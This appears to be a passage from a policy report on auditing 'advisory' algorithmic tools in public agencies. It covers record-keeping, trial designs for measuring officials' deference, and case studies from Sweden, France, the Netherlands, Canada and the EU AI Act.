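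Cut-offs need to be recorded as carefully as the model. Until 7 September 2022, a Swedish jobseeker who had been out of work for 220 days got a recommendation for a programme if their score was below 0.2. From the next day, the cut-off started to rise after 180 days of unemployment, so the same person with the same score could get a different recommendation. An auditor who did not know about the change might blame the model or the caseworker.

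Time spent on a file is the least reliable field. A log can record that a file was open for eleven minutes, but not whether the official was reading it or talking on the phone. Very short times are more informative, because an official who confirms 200 outputs in a row within six seconds each can't have read the files.

An agency could ask for the official's earlier view and her reasons for agreeing with the tool in only a random sample of cases, but it should not stop asking for them entirely. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, asks organisations to log every override and the reasons for it. That log alone would not cover the cases in which officials agreed with the tool, which is where automation bias would occur. Elsewhere, the toolkit also asks organisations to record, among other things, the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions.

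The records also have to outlast the tool, unlike the AMAS data that Austria's employment service had to delete.

### What missing fields cost

The Swedish agency stored each recommendation but had no single field for the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer had to infer it. She counted people recommended for job search assistance as assigned to a programme unless a caseworker had logged a departure to independent search. She counted most others as assigned only if they started a programme within three months or a caseworker referred them to a local office.

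These rules are sensible, but they can misclassify people in both directions. If the tool recommends that Anna search alone and her caseworker instead books her on a course that starts in four months, the data would show agreement because the course starts so late. If the tool had recommended the course and the caseworker had agreed, the same late start would look like disagreement. A drop-down menu with three options would have prevented both errors.

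The agency also did not mark which runs of the model led to a decision. The software produced a new record during routine updates too, so Rambjer removed records that repeated an identical one within a month, about 4 per cent of the total. The agency logged only the 3,161 reasons that caseworkers gave for rejecting job search assistance, and 86 per cent of them were free text, which someone had to read and classify by hand. Free text is still useful, because a fixed menu would have hidden any reason its designers had not thought of. A short menu with an optional comment would be easier to analyse.

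The American county in the child protection case kept some unusually good records. It stored a score for every report, whether or not the team could see the score, and logged whether the facilitator had consulted it. It also kept the raw probability behind each score, which let Haim and Vaithianathan test whether a change of colour affected decisions.

For the period before the launch, the county had no reliable record of which teams met in the morning, so the researchers could not subtract any earlier gap between morning and afternoon decisions. A one-word field recording "morning" or "afternoon" for each team would have been enough.

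Other gaps limited what the study could examine. Attendance lists were missing for many meetings, and matching the remaining lists to supervisors left only 22,804 records. The child's race was unknown in 44 per cent of records because it came from whoever had called the hotline. Staff were more likely to confirm it for families they already knew, so children whose race was recorded probably differ from the rest. This makes it hard to tell whether the score affected Black and white families differently.

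### Finding out what officials would have done

Even a complete case file doesn't show what the official would have decided without the tool's output, so an agency must have officials decide some cases without it.

The most direct way is to calculate the output for every case but display it only in a random selection. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes doing this with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, and calls it the first field experiment of its kind. The judge decided whether to require cash bail from people who had just been arrested or release them on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scored each person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a formula converted the scores into a recommendation.

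*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when it was visible and in about 70 per cent when it was hidden. Showing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a much smaller influence than the 75.5 per cent figure alone might suggest. The table, calculated from the paper's published counts, shows how often the judge required cash bail.

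| Tool's recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The overall rate of cash bail barely changed, because the judge required it more often when the tool recommended it and less often when the tool did not. An auditor who had only the totals would have missed this influence. The researchers could see it because they had also stored the recommendation in cases where it was hidden from the judge. They also found that the judge's decisions became no more accurate. These are interim results about one judge, and a caseworker with a supervisor might respond differently.

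Hiding the output raises an ethical problem if it would have helped. In child protection, a team might close a report without seeing that the child had a score of 20. Hiding the score is easier to defend before anyone has tested the tool, because nobody knows whether displaying it protects children or misleads the team. It is harder to defend now in an agency that closely resembles the one in Colorado, where children seemed to suffer fewer injuries when teams had the score. An agency could still calculate scores without showing them for a few months *before* launch, since nobody would lose anything they already had. That would give it a baseline for how often teams' decisions agree with the scores, although conditions might change by launch.

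Staggered access is easier to organise. An agency with twelve offices could introduce the tool in two randomly chosen offices each month and compare offices that have it with those still waiting. A new budget or a scandal would affect both groups. But twelve offices is a small sample, staff may move between them, and the comparison ends once the last office has the tool. The agency would need to keep hiding the output in a small share of cases to find out whether the tool's influence later grows or fades.

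Officials can also record a provisional decision before they see the tool's output, which shows the change in each decision and not only the average change. But recording a decision first may make an official slower to change her mind, or she may write down what she expects the tool to recommend. An agency can check for both effects by asking for provisional decisions in a random half of cases and comparing the final decisions with those in the other half.

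In a blind second review, another official reads the file without the tool's output and makes her own decision. Officials often disagree with each other even without a tool, so it is better to compare how often the first officials and the blind reviewers match the tool's recommendation than to count their disagreements. If the first officials match it in 85 per cent of cases and the reviewers in 75 per cent, the output may have raised the match rate by about 10 percentage points. But the reviewers haven't met the clients, and the first officials' notes may reveal what the tool recommended. If reviewers also reread cases that the first officials decided without the output, the results would show how much of the gap comes from these differences.

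None of these designs tests whether officials notice errors unless the agency knows which outputs were wrong. To test this, the agency can plant wrong scores in simulated cases, since misleading officials about real families would be indefensible. The ICO toolkit similarly lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Staff may read invented files more carefully than real ones, so good performance in the exercise is weaker evidence that they notice errors in practice than bad performance is that they miss them.

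The exercise should include correct scores too, since otherwise an official could get full marks by rejecting everything. If she gets 20 cases, half with wrong scores, and rejects six wrong scores and two correct ones, she seems to have some ability to tell them apart. Ten cases of each kind are too few to grade her individually, but the agency could learn a lot by pooling the results of fifty officials.

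### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose an agency wants to know whether displaying a score raises the share of reports that officials investigate from 40 to 45 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real (80 per cent power), and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the score has no effect. With *p* as the rate without the score and *q* as the rate with it, the number of cases it needs in each group is roughly:

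*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The square bracket is 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875, and the squared difference is 0.0025. This gives about 1,530 cases in each group, or 3,060 in total. An agency with 300 reports a month would need a little over ten months to collect them. Smaller effects take many more cases to detect, and a rise from 40 to 42.5 per cent would take about 6,080 per group.

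The formula assumes that each case is a separate piece of evidence. In the American county, about 130,000 records covered only 37,079 reports, because many reports named several children, and the team made one decision for each report. Counting each child as a separate decision would make the results look more certain than they are.

Officials create the same problem if the agency randomises by official, so that some always see the score and others never do. A strict official is strict in all her cases, so her fiftieth decision adds less information than a first decision by someone else. To allow for this, the agency multiplies *n* by:

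1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of cases per official, and *r* measures how alike one official's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different officials) to 1 (identical). If each official handles 50 cases and *r* is 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, and the agency needs about 5,280 cases and 106 officials in each group. Even with 500 cases per official, it would still need about 80 officials in each group, which many agencies do not have.

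Randomising by case avoids most of this problem, because every official then has some cases with the score and some without, and her strictness affects both equally. But officials carry habits from one case to the next. Raji and Liu point out that an official who sees a score in only half her cases may ignore it to be consistent, even though she would have used it if she had seen it in every case.

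In the simplest version of their model, the chance that an official follows the tool when it conflicts with her own view is *b* + *as*, where *s* is the share of her cases in which she sees the tool's score. Suppose officials would investigate 40 per cent of reports on their own, the tool would recommend investigating 50 per cent, *b* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.4. If officials see the score in half their cases, they follow it in 50 per cent of conflicts and investigate 45 per cent of the reports for which they see it. If they see it in every case, they follow it in 70 per cent of conflicts and investigate 47 per cent of reports. The agency's trial would correctly measure a rise of 5 percentage points, but this would underestimate the effect of a full launch by 2 points.

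A trial that shows officials only half the scores will also exaggerate the effect if officials stop responding when they see too many high scores. Raji and Liu simulated such habits using data from Dane County, and found that changing how the scores were distributed among judges could change the estimated effect up to tenfold for some groups, but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed rules that the researchers had chosen, so the results show how far a trial could mislead, but they don't show that the Dane County trial did. An agency with enough staff could test for the problem by showing some officials the score in all their cases, some in half and some in none.

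### When to stop calling a tool advisory

Some findings should lead an agency to withdraw the description:

- Officials accept planted wrong scores about as often as right ones, although the file contains evidence of the error.
- When an official's provisional view conflicts with the output she nearly always switches, and her reasons mention nothing except the output.
- Officials routinely confirm a certain kind of output without opening the file.
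- Officials who want to depart from the output can't, because the software lacks the option or their caseload leaves no time.

A high rate of agreement with the tool doesn't show that officials deferred to it, since they may have reached the same view independently. Strong influence doesn't show deference either, because an official who changes her mind after a score prompts her to check a family's history has used her own judgement.

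A tool may support the official's decision in some cases and effectively make it in others. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who properly considers the successful candidates but accepts, without proper consideration, the rejection of those the software has marked red. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers described such tools as decision support, while the regulator's evidence suggested that often no one was meaningfully involved. A public agency that looked only at averages could make the same mistake, because its officials might debate medium scores at length but never question a low one. An auditor should therefore check each level of output separately.

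The agency should decide in advance what would count as failure, such as officials accepting more than 80 per cent of the planted errors. Otherwise it will be tempted to treat whatever number it gets as acceptable. Without any of these records, an agency can truthfully say only that its rules allow officials to disagree with the tool.

### Can the log itself discourage disagreement?

Everything in the record that helps an auditor study the tool could also help a manager monitor the official. A caseworker who knows that the software times her and stores her first opinion next to the model's may decide that agreeing is safer, and the audit would then reduce the discretion it was meant to measure.

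Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the UK regulator's view that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. It also cites the regulator's advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output. A reviewer who fears being flagged could reject an occasional output at random, which would improve her figures but harm the person whose case she picked.

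Agencies can reduce the risk by keeping the detailed logs away from line managers. An audit unit could hold them under coded names, report results by office, and collect timings for a few weeks a year rather than continuously. The unit must still be able to identify individuals in some cases, because under the ICO toolkit organisations should also be able to re-examine decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". The unit could keep the key to the codes and use it only when there is evidence of serious misconduct.

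An agency can test whether logging discourages its officials from disagreeing with the tool. It could record timings and provisional views for a random half of its officials, and only the tool's output and the final decision for the rest. If the first group departs from the tool's output less often, the agency should log less.

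## Who can audit such a tool, and what access do they need?

An agency's own audit unit can make good use of detailed logs, because it already has the files and knows how the office works. But it usually answers to the managers who chose the tool, so outsiders have little reason to trust its findings. Independent reviewers tend to have less access, and several cannot make the agency change anything. The table compares the main ones. Their powers differ between countries, so it gives only the usual position in Europe.

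| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Expertise | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit unit | Low | Nearly everything, if managers agree | Knows the work; skill with models varies | Managers decide |
| National audit office | High | Wide legal right to files and staff | Strong on controls, growing on models | Reports to parliament but gives no orders |
| Data protection authority | High | Can demand information and inspect | Strong on data law | Can ban the processing, subject to appeal |
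| Ombudsman | High | The file behind a complaint, and the agency's answers | Strong on fair procedure | Recommends |
| Court | High | What the parties file or the court orders them to produce | Law, with experts if needed | Can annul a decision or end the tool's use |
| Affected person | High | At most, their own file | Knows the facts of one case | Can appeal or sue |
| Journalists and researchers | High | What they can get through requests or agreements | Often strong on statistics | Publicity only |

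### Reviewers inside the agency

France's national family benefits fund, the CNAF, scores more than 13 million households every month for the risk that it has overpaid them, and inspectors then decide whom to check. Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* reports that since March 2025 the fund has had an ethics committee of lawyers, technology specialists and representatives of benefit recipients. The committee examines each planned algorithm and can require changes, a power most internal reviewers lack.

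In the minutes of a working group, CNAF (2025) recorded a warning that the law might treat the tool as automated decision-making if the score determines the decision, even when a person is involved. CNAF still argued in court in January 2026 that the rules on automated decisions did not apply, according to *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading a case against the fund.

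Some of the organisations suing the fund have seats on the committee, which is how they obtained an internal study of which households get high scores. Having critics on an internal committee makes its work more credible, but the fund may now be more careful about what it shows them.

### Audit offices

A national audit office can ask for the same files as an internal unit without depending on the agency's goodwill. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published joint guidance in 2020, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, and later updated it. The guidance covers project management, data, model development, use in practice and evaluation, and describes the risks to look for at each stage. An audit office that has the original data and settings can also rebuild a model and check whether it gives the same scores.

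The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, tested nine government algorithms in 2022. Its framework covers governance, models and data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements. The other six included a police tool that predicts where and when crime is likely. The police had not checked it for bias.

In October 2024 the same office published a survey in which 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they were using, and had entered only about 5 per cent in the public algorithm register. Because the survey relied on self-reporting, it would have missed any tool that the organisations had forgotten or did not regard as AI.

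These reviews mainly concern whether an agency has its tool under control. The Dutch office does not seem to have estimated how far any tool changed officials' decisions, although it is well placed to do so. It could ask every agency with an advisory tool how often officials' decisions match the output when they see it and when they don't. It could then publish a list of the agencies that couldn't answer, though it could not order them to stop using their tools.

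### Regulators and ombudsmen

A data protection authority can give such an order, but it enforces data protection law, which may not require it to find out what officials do with a tool. In the AMAS case, for example, nobody measured advisers' behaviour, and the British Information Commissioner did not need to establish how caseworkers used IPIC.

An ombudsman starts from a complaint, which can show clearly what happened in one case. The Defender of Rights' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) describes a French pupil who applied for a school place in 2021 through Affelnet, a platform that ranks pupils by points. She was turned down for every school on her list. Her parents were surprised because her grades were good, so they asked to see the figures and found a score of 0.000 for her school results. The education authority then corrected the mistake.

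By law, the regional director of education makes these decisions with the help of a committee. The Defender, France's ombudsman, investigated what the committee had done in this case, but the education authority supplied no information about the committee's involvement or its members' opinions. The Defender concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic. Almost anyone who looked at the file would have questioned the zero, so it worked much like a planted error in a test.

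The Defender suspects that the software alone decides many such cases, but it cannot tell from one complaint how many. Complaints about algorithms are also rare, because people see the outcome but not the process behind it. If the software had recorded the girl's results as slightly lower than they were, her parents might never have asked.

French law gives people some rights to find out how an algorithm affected a decision about them. An agency that relied on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the agency must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to them. A decision without the required statement can be invalid, but agencies face no penalty for breaking most of the other transparency rules, such as the duty to publish how their main algorithms work.

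The Defender also suggests a different test for automated decisions, proposed by the legal scholar Liane Huttner. An agency would have to treat a decision as fully automated if the tool's output was "directly applicable", meaning clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision itself. An auditor could apply this test by examining the tool's design, without measuring anything. But the test would miss a ranked list, which specifies no decision about anyone but can still determine whom an inspector looks at.

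### What Swedish journalists tested without the model

Journalists have no special right of access, but they can spend years on one tool. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined how Sweden's Social Insurance Agency chose which applications to investigate for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. A model scored the applications, and those with the highest scores automatically went to investigators.

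Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how the agency refused requests for information for three years from October 2021, including requests for the number of people the model had flagged. As an experiment, the reporters then asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it called those confidential too.

The reporters obtained the dataset that the agency had withheld by asking the ISF, an independent body that supervises the agency. The ISF had concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment, but the agency had rejected this finding. The dataset covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017 and showed whether investigators had found a mistake in each application. The model had selected 5,082 of these people, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

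Without the random group, nobody could have known how often people make mistakes when the model does not select them. Lighthouse Reports also used the group to estimate who applies. For example, 43.94 per cent of the group were men, which gave an estimate of 429,614 men among the 977,730 applicants. With a sample of 1,047, the margin of error on that share is about 3 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gaps in the table below. Each ratio in the table is for the first group relative to the second.

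| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection with no mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence of unfairness is strongest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random group, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them less often. The model was right more often when it selected people from the other three groups, which the agency could cite in its defence. But these groups still made up a larger share of the people selected than of the people who made mistakes in the random group, because the model missed more of the mistakes that everyone else made.

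The agency had also designed its own fairness test. In the first step, a group fails if its share of the model's selections is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. A group that fails goes on to a second step, which compares its share of selections with its share of the mistakes found. If it fails that step too, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

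Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps. Only people with higher education, whose share had halved, failed the first step, and every group passed the second. The first step is very lenient towards large groups. Suppose a quarter of applicants have a foreign background, and the model selects them at 2.5 times the rate of everyone else. They would make up 45 per cent of those selected, which is less than double their share of applicants, so the model would pass. Similarly, women could make up 78 per cent of those selected before men's share fell by half.

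The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Britain's DWP defends its trial similarly, although an investigation is itself a burden. When the reporters asked why the agency had a fairness test if an investigation did no harm, it said only that it had considered one "appropriate".

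The data are from 2017, and the agency refused to release anything newer, so the model may have improved since. Lighthouse Reports had neither the code nor the list of inputs, and could not work out why the model favoured some groups. It also could not tell whether investigators approached the model's selections with more suspicion than the random ones, which would have affected how many mistakes they found.

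### The French fund in court

The campaigners in France had the opposite problem, because they had code but no data on outcomes. One of them says in an interview in Viva Magazine, *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, that in 2023 the fund released the 2011 and 2014 versions of its model and blacked out the criteria it was still using. The campaigners ran simulated households through the code, and the scores rose as they added signs of poverty. These tests showed how the model worked, but not how often the households it flagged had been overpaid.

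Fifteen organisations took the fund to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more have joined. The organisations want the court to annul the fund's refusal to withdraw the tool. They argue that the score is an automated decision under *SCHUFA* and that it discriminates against groups including poor and disabled people.

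The software lists cases for inspectors from highest score to lowest, so they can see who ranks above whom even though, according to the fund, they never see the scores. La Quadrature du Net quotes November 2025 minutes of the fund's ethics committee, which record that, because of this order, inspectors check almost every case in the top 1 per cent and far fewer lower down. In 2021 the fund checked 254,158 households because of a high score, or about 1.9 per cent of the total. This evidence is more direct than anything the Austrian courts had about AMAS, but it only concerns who gets checked. Inspectors may use their own judgement once a check has begun.

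Nobody has published the data needed to settle the dispute over discrimination. The fund's internal study found that people on several low-income benefits are over-represented among the highest 5 per cent of scores, but in court the fund has called that study unreliable. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports the fund's explanation that it recalculates some of these benefits every quarter from what people declare, so errors are more common. This is plausible, but someone would need a random sample of checks, like the Swedish one, to find out whether the extra checks match the extra errors.

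The Defender of Rights has sided with the claimants. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* quotes an unpublished opinion to the court in which the Defender says that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established". The fund calls the tool a decision aid and stresses that it accounts for less than 1 per cent of checks, but with 31.5 million checks in 2024, that could still be up to 315,000.

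The fund changed the model during the case. On 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new version, in use since that month, and the coefficient for each variable. Anyone can convert a coefficient β into an odds ratio, *e*^β, which shows how strongly the variable raises the score. With an odds ratio of 2, for example, a household with a 10 per cent risk would move to about 18 per cent. But in February the claimants still had not seen the 2018 version, which the fund was using when it made the decision they are challenging. They added a fallback argument that the new version is unlawful as well.

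La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in the spring of 2026 and wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. As of early October, there is no public sign of a ruling. A court has the strongest powers of any reviewer, but it can take so long to rule that the agency has already replaced the tool.

### What registers show and omit

Any reviewer first has to know that a tool exists. Canada's government published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which come from 42 of the more than 200 federal bodies. Each entry gives details including the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and stage of development. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government staff.

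One entry covers Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. Das and colleagues could not tell from the entry whether an officer may ignore a flag, has to screen the person, or treats the flag as an informal hint, so the register does not show whether the tool is advisory.

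The entries also rarely mention how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise errors. Chinook, software that immigration officials use to process visa applications, is not listed by name, though it may be listed under another name. Das and colleagues conclude that such registers also shape what the public regards as open to challenge, but their study covers only the register's text, so it cannot show that effect. Many of the gaps may simply exist because the form had no field for what officials do with an output.

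The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The template covers how the tool fits into the decision, what staff review, what training they need and how people can appeal. But departments describe their own practice, can leave out sensitive details, and do not have to say how often staff depart from the tool's output.

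A register with a few more fields could settle whether a tool is advisory in practice. The agency would state what happens if the official does nothing, whether she needs approval to disagree, how often officials disagree, and when someone last measured the tool's influence, or that no one ever has.

### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act will help auditors, but later than planned, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If the Act covers the French fund's new model at all, the model might be exempt until August 2030, the deadline for public systems already in service. The fund plans to simplify the model in 2027, and it is unclear whether this would count as a significant change that brings the duties forward.

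High-risk systems will have to log events automatically. An agency must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many use audits. If a score predicts whether a child will leave home within two years, an auditor needs logs at least two years old to compare officials' departures from the score with the outcomes. The required logs cover the system's operation, so an agency could comply without recording the official's own view or reasons.

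The Act requires the agency to assign human oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider must design the system so that these staff can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard an output. The Defender of Rights notes that much depends on technical standards, which were still in preparation in 2024. An auditor could also test compliance directly by asking a caseworker to disregard an output and recording how long it takes.

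Before first using such a system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights and notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The assessment must also explain how human oversight will work. It describes what the agency intends, so auditors should compare it with the case records a year later. Public bodies must also register their use of these systems in an EU database. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public can't see, so a European version of Canada's border tool would be less visible than the original.

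Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation the Act requires, which may be the most useful change for auditors. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether the agency broke the law, they can ask for a technical test of the system. A body like the ISF would then not have to rely on the agency's cooperation. These powers don't help with a tool outside the high-risk class, such as one exempt under Article 6(3).

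### Secrecy and tiered access

The reason agencies most often give for refusing access is that fraudsters would game the system. In 2022, France's commission on access to administrative documents (Cada) accepted this argument for the fund's live model, because its variables and coefficients would reveal how the fund chose whom to check. But Cada found that the fund could release the variables and coefficients of retired models. Cada's opinions do not bind agencies.

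The argument that disclosure helps people cheat depends on what they could do with the information. A claimant who learns that late declarations raise the score may start declaring on time, which is what the agency wants. There is a real risk that a claimant who learns that being single raises the score could lie about living alone. But nobody can avoid a check by learning that the model wrongly selects women more often than men. The Swedish agency withheld that kind of result too, and would not explain how releasing it could help anyone cheat.

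The French fund, CNAF, has now published the live model that it said it had to protect. If gaming is a serious problem, the checks the model triggers should find fewer overpayments relative to random checks over the next year or two. The fund could publish both figures. CNAF reports in a press file that detected fraud rose from €449.2 million in 2024 to €508.8 million in 2025, but this rise came before the model was published, so it isn't evidence either way.

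Estimates of fraud also deserve scrutiny, because agencies use them to justify secrecy. The Swedish agency claimed that it lost SEK 800 million a year to parents who cheated deliberately. Lighthouse Reports found that, in a random sample of applications, the agency had counted every one with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without establishing intent. Under that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent, but the share fell to just over 6 per cent when the threshold was four days.

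Trade secrets are a weaker ground for refusal, because the agency agreed to the contract. France's Defender of Rights points out that an agency there legally needs a supplier's consent to disclose the supplier's code. An agency can ask for that consent, and for audit rights, before it buys. This matters in Canada, where outside vendors built 38 per cent of the systems on the register.

Privacy is the strongest of the three. A use audit needs records about real families and jobseekers, and even a trained model can reveal personal data. Cada refused to release a model that France's highest civil court uses to remove names from judgments, because someone might use the model to recover the names. The ISF protected people by splitting its data into five versions, one for each characteristic, so that nobody could combine them. But this also prevented the journalists from testing whether the model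 especially disadvantaged women with a foreign background.

A cleared auditor working in a secure room could have run that test and released only the totals. Agencies can give different reviewers different levels of access:

| Who | What they should see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The register entry, retired models, and totals for errors, departures and group differences | None |
| The person concerned | Their own inputs and output, and how the official used them | Proof of identity |
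| Accredited researchers | Case records linked to outcomes, without names | A secure room and a privacy check before publication |
| Audit offices, regulators and courts | The working model, cut-offs, full case records and staff | A duty of confidentiality |

Under this arrangement, the agency should have to show what harm a particular disclosure would cause before withholding an item from the public. It should not choose which researchers are accredited or veto what they publish. Someone outside the agency should review refusals quickly, because three years of letters is too long to wait for a figure that is already in an annual report.

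The drawback of tiered access is that the public has to trust people who have seen material it can't. An auditor who depends on the agency for future access may soften the findings. Rotating auditors would help, as would letting a second team repeat the analysis on the same records.

Access also achieves little if the agency can ignore the result. The ISF had the data, found unequal treatment and published its conclusion, but the agency disagreed. Green proposes that agencies justify their tools publicly before using them, and a similar duty could apply after a critical audit. The agency could have, for example, three months to correct the fault or publish evidence that the auditor was wrong. If it did neither, the data protection authority or a court could suspend the tool while officials continued to decide cases without it.
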